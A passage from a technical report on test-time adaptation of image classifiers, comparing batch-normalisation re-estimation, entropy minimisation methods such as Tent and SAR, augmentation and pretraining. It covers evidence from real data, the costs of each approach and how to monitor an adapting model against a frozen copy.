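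The 0.1% in the last column is chance accuracy for 1,000 classes. After adaptation stopped, Tent and SAR relied on statistics accumulated over too few batches to be usable. SHOT-IM, another method that updates the network's weights, retained the training statistics and stayed at 32%. A developer who may need to interrupt adaptation should test this case and keep the original network available as a fallback.

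### Evidence from real data

Much less evidence comes from real data. Schneider and colleagues tried re-estimation on several sets of unmodified images. It lowered the error from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects. It gave no gain on ImageNetV2. These sets are a poor test of the method's main use because it should work best on a stream of images from one degraded camera, and none of them is such a stream.

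*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested adaptation methods on real images that change over the years, including satellite pictures. When the mix of classes also shifted, Tent, SAR and two other methods performed worse than the unadapted model on the satellite pictures, even with large batches. These changes are natural distribution shifts and not mainly losses of quality, but the mix of classes is just as likely to shift in a stream of degraded images.

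Later work has moved only partly towards real streams. *ADVMEM* (2025) takes realistically ordered sequences of the same object from real video, but then adds synthetic corruptions. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) uses real recordings of muscle signals and treats each session as a new condition. Its method gives the new statistics more weight as more data arrive, which is sensible for any sensor that starts up in unfamiliar conditions.

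A developer can run a better test by comparing an adapting model with a frozen copy on data recorded at the intended site. The inputs should stay in their original order, because shuffling them would remove the runs of similar images that cause adaptation to fail. Batch sizes and time limits should match those of actual use.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Data | Computation | Access to the model | Monitoring in use |
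|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Labelled training data and a good guess about the degradation | Extra training, none in use | Weights and training code | Regular labelled checks |
| Pretrained model | Labelled data for testing, and usually some for fine-tuning | Little training, but often a larger model in use | Weights, or only a paid service | The same checks, repeated when the supplier changes the model |
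| New normalisation statistics | A few dozen unlabelled inputs from the same conditions | About 6% more time per batch | Weights, and batch-normalisation layers | Whether the conditions and the mix of classes are steady |
| Entropy minimisation | A continuing supply of unlabelled batches | About 2.5 times as long per batch | Weights and gradients | Constant checks for collapse, with an automatic reset |

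The times come from the measurements by Sreeram and colleagues and will differ on other hardware.

New statistics work well for a fixed camera on a production line, where dirt or poor light affects every picture in the same way and the products are well mixed. They work less well for a wildlife camera, because every picture in a batch may show the same animal. If the degradation is known and stable, training on it is safer than either form of adaptation, because the developer can test the finished model before anyone relies on it. That training can include a small amount of real data from the site, as it did in the speech experiments.

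Pretraining is the easiest option when conditions vary from one image to the next, because it does not depend on neighbouring inputs. Its main drawback is that developers rarely know which corruptions the training data contained. Many current vision transformers have no batch-normalisation layers, and developers cannot change the weights of a model behind a paid service, so they often cannot adapt the strongest pretrained models by re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics.

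An adapting model also needs different monitoring, because it drifts away from the version the developer tested. Rising confidence doesn't show that the model is accurate, since entropy minimisation raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. It is more useful to track how often the model predicts each class and how often it disagrees with a frozen copy, and to have people label a small sample of the disagreements.
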